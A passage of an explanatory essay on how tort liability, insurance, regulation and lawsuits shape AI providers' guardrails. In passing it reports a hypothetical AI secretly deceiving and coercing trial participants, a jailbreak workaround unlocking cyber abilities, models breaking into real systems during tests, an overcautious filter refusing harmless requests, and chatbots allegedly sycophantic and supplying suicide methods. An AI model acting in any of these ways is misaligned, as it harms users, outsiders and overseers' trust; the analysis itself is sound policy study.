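Negligence works better than strict liability in the two middle rows. Shavell explains that taking reasonable care removes liability entirely under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. The provider therefore gains more from being careful under negligence, and leaves out the guardrail only when both problems occur together.

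Negligence has this advantage only if a careless provider pays for every attack. Half of the attacks would have happened even with the guardrail, and the provider can argue that its carelessness did not cause those. If courts can tell which attacks the guardrail would have prevented, carelessness costs the provider at most $10 million a year. Either problem alone then reduces the saving from the guardrail to $5 million or less, so the provider doesn't build it even under negligence.

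A provider can also argue that the criminal, who chose to attack, was the real cause of the harm. American courts are less willing to accept this argument when the crime was the very thing that reasonable care should have prevented, but they have only begun to apply that rule to chatbots. Suppose a court using strict liability assigned 60% of the responsibility to the criminal, who pays nothing, and made the provider pay only the other 40%. The guardrail would then save the provider $4 million, compared with nothing if the court held the criminal solely responsible.

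Victims with small losses may not sue. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on legal and other costs for every dollar that victims receive. If 10,000 people each lose $500 to a scam that an AI model helped to write, they lose $5 million in total, but none would gain by suing alone.

### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risks

No provider could pay for the damage from a pandemic that its model helped start. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging companies for such risks before any catastrophe happens. Companies would be strictly liable for the harm their AI systems cause. Courts would also award punitive damages, beyond the victims' losses, when a system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a disaster.

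Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and secretly deceives and coerces people into taking part. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

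The calculation is right only if deploying such a system almost always leads to a lawsuit like this one. If only one dangerous system in ten causes a near miss, developers would pay an average of $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Shavell's reasoning about injurers who escape liability implies that courts would have to award ten times as much, and a company might then be unable to pay the punitive damages either.

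Current law makes these awards difficult to obtain. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the victims' losses. According to Weil's summary, there is also no precedent for basing the amount on harm that never happened. Weil thinks courts have the power to change these rules but legislatures are more likely to do so. A statute would also let companies know in advance what they might owe.

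Weil would also require companies to carry liability insurance, with larger policies for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A company could release its model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it at an affordable price, or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. This would give someone more cautious a say in the release when the company's executives underestimate the danger.

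*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and tends to reduce it when they can't. Suppose the provider that can pay only $400 million must insure against the whole $1 billion. If the insurer can check for the guardrail, a fair premium is $20 million without it and $10 million with it. The provider builds the guardrail because doing so saves $10 million in premiums.

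If the insurer can't check whether the provider has built the guardrail, the premium is the same either way and the guardrail saves the provider nothing. Compulsory insurance could then make the hospitals less safe. An uninsured provider would spend $3 million on an equally good guardrail to save $4 million of its own money, but a fully insured provider would have no financial reason to build it.

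### Objections to Weil's proposal

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. Weil replies that it would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments should reward public benefits with subsidies instead of letting companies impose risks on others. This reply is less convincing for a useful model that no government subsidises, because its developer would pay for all the harm but could not charge for all the benefits.

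Another difficulty is that nobody can reliably measure a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. In the clinical trial case, punitive damages would fall to $200 million if the jury chose 0.02% and rise to $20 billion if it chose 2%. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. But a single mistaken verdict could bankrupt a company, whereas a regulator can correct a rule as evidence improves.

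Heavy damages could also increase over-refusal, because a provider is liable for harm from misuse but rarely for harm from refusing. Suppose the $6 million guardrail also blocks security testers from work worth $7 million more to them than they would have paid the provider. The total cost is then $13 million, more than the $10 million of harm the guardrail prevents. A fully liable provider would still build it, because it would spend $6 million to avoid $10 million in damages.

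Weil accepts that the proposal works poorly if near misses are rare. A company might also prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. To discourage this, Weil wants punitive damages to depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

### How insurance could reward guardrails

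An insurer can charge less for a safer building, or refuse to insure a dangerous one. In 1894, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new fire hazards of electrical equipment, and they came to use its mark of approval to decide whether to provide cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also describes a project that used insurers' claims records to develop safety measures for anaesthesia, after which fewer patients died and premiums fell.

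An insurer could attack a hosted model to test its safety filters and offer a lower premium if they held up. It could also refuse to cover break-ins unless the provider monitored accounts. Like the discount, that condition would reward the provider for adding a guardrail, but excluding all AI-related losses would not.

Insurers have trouble doing this because they know too little about the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains that insurers often can't see which models a company runs or whether its claimed safeguards exist. They also fear that a single fault could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so an insurer can't spread this risk by covering more companies.

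### Which insurers have excluded AI

Many insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording is among the broadest. CSIS, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that it would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse to pay on a mere allegation that AI was involved. Great American, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway have also filed for exclusions. AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" in its filing and expected claims to increase, but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion.

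Smaller insurers can use standard wording from Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes policy forms for much of the American market. ISO's generative AI exclusion for general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. *The Information* reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

Although insurers are permitted to exclude AI, Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was still in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. That share may have fallen since then. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's warning that many companies have lost cover for AI without realising it. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, so she has a commercial interest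 in the problem.

Silent cover weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents and charges nothing extra for poor guardrails. An exclusion makes the company bear the loss itself, which should make it more careful if it has the money to pay. An exclusion does little to change the behavior of a company that the loss would bankrupt.

These exclusions mostly affect downstream firms. They affect providers only if those firms demand safer models or ask providers to share the losses, and providers' contracts limit such sharing. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the amount that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says Anthropic and others have comparable terms. A clinic that pays $50,000 a year could recover at most $50,000, even if the model's mistake cost it millions. Providers offer separate protection against copyright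 and similar claims.

Tsoy's finding that shifting liability between a provider and its customers changes nothing may not hold here, because a small clinic may be unable to pay. The hospital in the running example has no contract with the provider, so the cap would not limit the hospital's claim.

### What cover providers have

OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for new AI risks in October 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report that CSIS cites. That would cover less than a third of the $1 billion attack. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged the insurance, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that develop AI models.

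Anthropic has likewise warned investors that its policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the harm AI could cause, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Its insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. In the prospectus, Anthropic also discloses that it has promised to cover some other parties' losses without any upper limit, and that insurance for its directors is becoming more expensive.

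Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that they would own. A captive can buy some cover from outside insurers, but otherwise the company is still risking its own money, so no independent insurer would have a reason to inspect its guardrails.

CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a government backstop for the largest losses, like the one for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but limits their liability. Weil opposes this model for AI because developers would no longer have to pay for the worst outcomes, and the proposal for punitive damages is meant to make them do so.

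### Does any insurer price guardrails?

A small market for AI insurance now exists, and some insurers consider safeguards. Beazley asks structured questions about how a company manages AI before covering it. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. But the highest limits are only $25 million to $50 million per customer, and insuring a mortgage tool against mistakes does not give anyone a reason to prevent criminal misuse of AI, such as an attack on a hospital.

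No insurer appears to offer a provider a lower premium for better misuse filters. Trout and colleagues propose a similar pricing method for AI agents, which they present as a goal, not as current practice. Insurers would test each system, set the premium partly by its safeguards, and eventually get data from providers on how customers use their models. Trout and colleagues believe policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance.

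They are less hopeful about misuse. They argue that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse, partly because insurance can affect how outsiders behave. Extortionists, for instance, may demand more from a victim they know is insured. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve a chatbot's accuracy than its resistance to attackers. It also cannot explain the earliest guardrails, because most of the exclusions and specialist policies date from 2025 or later, after Anthropic had published its first safety policy.

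### The lesson from cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking shows that even an established market may not reward the safeguards that work best. CSIS says this market took about 20 years to mature. It credits insurers' questionnaires with shaping what companies did to protect themselves, but says the market never developed a good way to verify customers' security. A questionnaire can lead a company to buy a security product without showing whether the product works. The same checklists may be of little use for AI. Hinton reports Kenneally's figure that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents.

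Insurers can also reduce what they pay by managing the lawsuits that follow an attack instead of preventing the next one. After a break-in, a cyber insurer often appoints a "breach coach", usually a lawyer, to direct the response. The lawyer has good reason to avoid a detailed written account of what failed, since victims could use it in court. But engineers need that account to fix the problem, and insurers need it to learn which safeguards deserve a discount.

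AI insurance could develop in the same way. To prevent this, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. Insurers could use the report to set premiums that reflect a provider's guardrails, but the provider might resist because a hospital could also use it to prove that the guardrails failed.

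## What laws and regulators require of hosted providers

A provider can refuse an insurer's request for a technical report, but it cannot lawfully withhold one that legislation requires. Most laws on advanced AI models require documents such as safety plans, test results and incident reports, while fewer require a guardrail that works. A company that promised a weak filter in its safety plan and then built it would satisfy a law that requires only a plan, even if criminals got past the filter every day.

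The last column of the table shows whether a provider could break each law because a guardrail was too weak, even with its paperwork in order.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Largest penalty | Applies from | Working guardrail required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Yes, in general terms |
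| EU ban on "nudification" | Companies that offer or use such AI systems | Keep them off the market | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Only what the company's framework promises |
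| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Only what the company's framework promises |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, protect minors | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater | January 2026 | Partly |
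| US Take It Down Act | Platforms that host users' content | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | Over $50,000 per violation | May 2026 for removals | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Social platforms, search services, pornography services | Limit illegal content, protect children | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater | March 2025 for illegal content | Partly, and many chatbots fall outside it |

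### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes the broadest duties, which apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the strongest models of 2023 had probably already reached. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as a criminal would, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

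These duties are very general, so the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. A provider can show that it complies with the Act by signing and following the code. Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale manipulation. The signatory decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, then adds guardrails until the model stays within those limits. The guardrails must also withstand attacks. The code's examples include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it gradually to vetted users.

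An attack on a hospital's network clearly falls under the second of these risks, so a European regulator could object to a filter that fails too often. But the company proposes its own limit on acceptable risk, and the Commission's AI Office has to show that the limit is unreasonable, relying largely on the company's own tests.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds both companies. The Commission could not fine model developers for breaching their duties until 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect.

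The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators and downstream firms, unless the models pose systemic risk. A developer that publishes the parameters of a very capable model therefore has the same duty to reduce risk as Anthropic or OpenAI, although it can't filter or monitor the copies other people run. As a result, only developers of weaker models have the incentive Qiu and colleagues described, to open a model in order to escape regulation.

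The EU's newest rule bans AI systems that "nudify" people, meaning that they produce sexual images of real people without consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The version that the European Parliament voted for in March 2026 exempted systems with effective safety measures against such images. Under that version, a general image model could stay on sale only if its guardrail worked, so publishing a safety plan would not be enough.

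Public anger over sexual images led legislators to add the ban to a package of amendments that otherwise relaxed the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators granted this delay in response to complaints from businesses.

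### California and New York

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and which safeguards they use.

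SB 53 requires a company to follow the safeguards it publishes but sets no minimum standard for them. California's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't comply. A company can lower its standard as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The first public dispute over the law arose in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model high risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that under the framework this rating required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Because companies write their own frameworks, they can word them loosely enough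 to make a violation hard to prove.

SB 53 would probably not cover the attack on the hospital. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight, so a break-in in which a criminal directs each step would not qualify. The definition also covers expert-level help with biological and chemical weapons, even when a person directs the model.

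The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 left the "single incident" condition out of its definition. Without that condition, a hundred break-ins that each cost $20 million might be counted together.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. That would not persuade a provider that cared only about profit to spend $6 million a year on the guardrail in the earlier example. But a company with a full year of revenue at that rate could face an EU fine of about $2 billion, so even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would justify spending $20 million to avoid it.

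The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and set up an office to oversee the law.

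California had already made a similar retreat. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed liability for catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later state bills' focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Industry pressure on legislators thus shaped what the law now requires of providers. Both states ended up requiring documents that the largest companies were already publishing in some form.

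SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, addresses harm to users. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which may include general assistants such as ChatGPT. The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot must refer users in crisis to a helpline. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing them sexual images.

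Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. A company whose chatbot has millions of users could therefore face many claims under SB 243, at $1,000 each. Families had sued chatbot companies under older laws before SB 243 took effect.

SB 243 puts its duties on whoever operates the chatbot. When a small company builds a companion app on a large provider's model, the small company, not the provider, has to comply. Such a rule can backfire if the provider leaves the safety work to its customers, as in Laufer and colleagues' model. The risk is lower when the provider runs its own chatbot, because it is then the operator.

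### Sexual images and private chatbots

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law from May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and try to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can fine platforms that don't comply.

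The removal duty applies mainly to services that host users' content. If someone makes an image with a hosted model and posts it on another platform, that platform has to remove it. The law gives the model's provider little reason to block the image in the first place, although the person who posts it risks prison.

Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. In Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), the UK communications regulator explained that a chatbot escapes the Act entirely if three things are true:

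- People can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users.
- It doesn't search several websites or databases to answer them.
- It can't generate pornography.

Someone could therefore use a private chatbot to plan a fraud without the provider breaking any duty under the Act. If the same chatbot searched the web, its search results would fall under the Act, but text or images produced without searching mostly would not. A provider could also come under the Act by letting users share their conversations with each other, so changing one feature can change its legal duties even if the model is no more or less dangerous.

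Grok made sexual images of real people both on the social network X and in a separate app. Ofcom could investigate X because users shared the images there, but it concluded that it could not investigate the app for creating illegal images. It could only consider whether the app needed age checks as a source of pornography. On 6 February 2026, it became a crime in Britain to create or request such an image of an adult without consent. This put the legal risk on the user, while the app's provider still had no matching duty under the Online Safety Act.

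The British government announced later that month that it intended to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. For services the Act already covers, Ofcom can demand documents and ask a court to block a site. It considers blocking a serious step because of the effect on free expression, and does not expect to seek it routinely.

### How a voluntary US system came to look like licensing

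The US has no federal law that sets safety standards for frontier models. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked for voluntary cooperation. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

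The order requires no guardrails and sets no penalty for companies that don't take part. This section of the order also cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order's direct threat is to criminals, since it directs the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that dangerous models could go undetected if developers declined to take part, if the definition was too narrow or if the review was too short.

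Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, imposing export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Its letter barred even foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff from using the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

The two sides described the danger differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow workaround, and that public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws without a workaround. Anthropic had an obvious interest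 in playing down the problem, but outsiders could check its specific technical claims, while the government kept its evidence private.

The dispute was also about how good a guardrail has to be. Anthropic argued that no provider can block every jailbreak, and that its safeguards aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive. It said that applying the government's apparent standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had no published rule for how many jailbreaks were too many. Shavell noted that such uncertainty can make a company overcautious, which may help explain why the filter Anthropic then trained with the government refused more harmless requests.

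The export controls affected a specific guardrail within three weeks. There is not yet public evidence that any of the laws in the table has done the same.

#### Doubts about the legal basis

It isn't clear that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the department's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department had used an "is informed" notice, which it uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence to export something. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly every foreign national.

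It is harder to say whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. The department itself has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has held that potential access to technology isn't a release.

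The department could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on large numbers of its replies, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, and the rules don't treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the US as an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, making similar arguments.

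Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong without waiting for a court ruling. A provider that sells to governments and large businesses can't easily defy a national security order, and it can switch off a hosted model in minutes. Regulators may therefore have more power over hosted providers in practice than the law gives them.

#### Approval before release

OpenAI soon had a similar experience without any formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". Axios reported that the administration cleared a wide release on 8 July.

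Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. His article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, reports that the administration finished the rules for its voluntary programme in early August but declined to publish them. Two months later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know, among other things, which models the programme covers.

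The comparison with licensing fits what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI delayed a launch until officials approved it. It fits the rules less well, because a normal licensing system tells companies what they must do to get a licence and lets them appeal a refusal. Conner fears that a president could use the secret system to reward friends or punish critics, and points to the administration's separate fight with Anthropic over military contracts. If companies come to think approval depends on political favour, they may spend more on good relations with officials than on better filters.

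The White House has also set deadlines under the accord that six companies signed in September. The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to settle dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as calling the accord nonbinding. But after the export controls, a company might hesitate to ignore a request from the same officials.

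### Attempts to override state law

While building this system, the administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

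Members of Congress tried again in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, found that its wording could override three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

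The draft's sponsors responded to the criticism with a narrower override of state law in the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally have kept their authority over how people use and deploy AI.

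The threat of a federal override can weaken a state law before Congress acts. A company that expects Congress to override SB 53 has less reason to set up a department to comply with it. But the possibility of many different state laws gives companies a reason to accept a federal one, which is partly why this bargaining continues.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

None of the federal bills on frontier safety had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change.

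The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would test models, and providers would mainly have to cooperate with them and report what happened. Obernolte has not formally joined this version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent testers, but it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In effect, it would write the administration's current practice into law. That could help both providers and the public if the approval criteria were published.

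The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even within the company. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, so this is the only one of the three that would clearly require guardrails to work. The regulator could also limit how quickly a company's models gained new abilities. One of the draft's three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican.

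The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Several models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, and some senators have pushed for liability for such break-ins. The rule would let a hospital recover its losses if an AI agent attacked it without instructions. The hospital might not recover them if a criminal told the agent to attack, because the developer could argue that the model did what its user intended.

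Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act this month, most of its measures would not apply until mid-2028, because the draft allows 18 months for them to take effect. Only the power to stop a dangerous model in an emergency would begin almost immediately. Passage is also far from certain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

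### Do the rules change what providers do?

Much of the law requires what leading providers were already doing, so it explains little about why they started. Anthropic published its first safety policy two years before California passed SB 53, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within nine months of Anthropic's. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks.

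But these early policies don't show that the companies acted without government pressure. In 2023 EU negotiators were rewriting the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, and OpenAI was publicly calling for licences for powerful ones. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Anthropic published its policy in September. Its founders may well have wanted one anyway, but they wrote it when strict regulation seemed more likely than it would two years later.

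The rules have probably changed more at companies that were less careful to begin with. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and missed its own May deadline for the final version. It released that version in August, the month the EU's duties began and three weeks after it signed the safety chapter of the code. The timing is consistent with the law having had an effect, although watchdog groups had also criticised xAI for the delay. The framework did not prevent the Grok images a few months later, so a law that makes a company write a safety plan may not lead it to build the right guardrail.

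Laws can also affect whether a company abandons a safeguard that has become expensive. Before SB 53, a company could quietly stop following its safety policy and risk only bad publicity. Now it has to announce and explain the change. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that companies decide how much their voluntary commitments cover, and asked Congress for mandatory standards and independent audits.

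Companies' lobbying suggests that they expect stricter rules to be a burden. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. A few months earlier, in its statement on the export controls, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. If stricter rules only required what Anthropic already did, the company would have had much less reason to offer Congress a weaker bill.

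## What the lawsuits against chatbot companies have changed

People harmed by a chatbot can sue without a new law from Congress, because negligence and consumer-protection law already apply to every company. By December 2026, dozens of families and at least ten US states had sued OpenAI. Most of the private suits concern harm to the user, such as suicide or delusions, and a smaller group concerns violence against other people. OpenAI and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, have added many protections since the first suits. Judges ordered almost none of these protections, and no case appears to have reached a jury verdict. Any effect of the suits has therefore come from their cost and publicity and from companies' fear of losing one.

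### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Families usually bring several claims together, because each requires different evidence. A design defect claim treats the chatbot as a faulty product. In California, where most private suits are filed, the family can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Liability is strict, so the family doesn't have to show that the company was careless. Lawyers for the first large group of California plaintiffs attributed the harm to ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, and its tendency to agree with the user (sycophancy).

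Plaintiffs who claim failure to warn allege that the company knew of a danger and didn't tell users. Plaintiffs who claim negligence argue that a reasonable company would have done more, for example by testing a model for longer or ending a dangerous conversation.

State attorneys general mainly argue instead that OpenAI deceived consumers about how safe ChatGPT is. They generally have to prove only that the company's statements were likely to mislead people, not that the chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case.

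One of OpenAI's defences is that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law doesn't apply. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) calls this a central question in the California cases. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families will have to prove carelessness.

Another possible defence is Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, such as a false accusation that a user posts on a social network. The defence is weaker for a chatbot because it generates its own replies, although a company can argue that the replies only rework what users and other writers supplied. Companies also invoke the First Amendment, which limits when courts can punish speech.

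Finally, defendants argue that something else caused the harm, such as the user's illness, the user's own decision or, when the victim is someone else, the user's crime. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide unless that person had a special duty to prevent it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in a lawsuit against Character.AI to proceed. Megan Garcia had sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of Character.AI's chatbots.

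Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words generated by a language model deserve the same protection as a person's. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in a conversation. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, stresses that Google and the founders had to stay in the case. Garcia had alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers.

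A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove them. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't decide whether Section 230 applied because Character.AI hadn't relied on it. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, which is a broader claim than *Garcia* supports.

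In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on terms they did not publish. The settlement ended the best chance of an early verdict and means no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning in that case. The questions about speech and products remain unsettled in other courts.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege in the complaint that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, including the one he used, offered to help write a suicide note, and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025).

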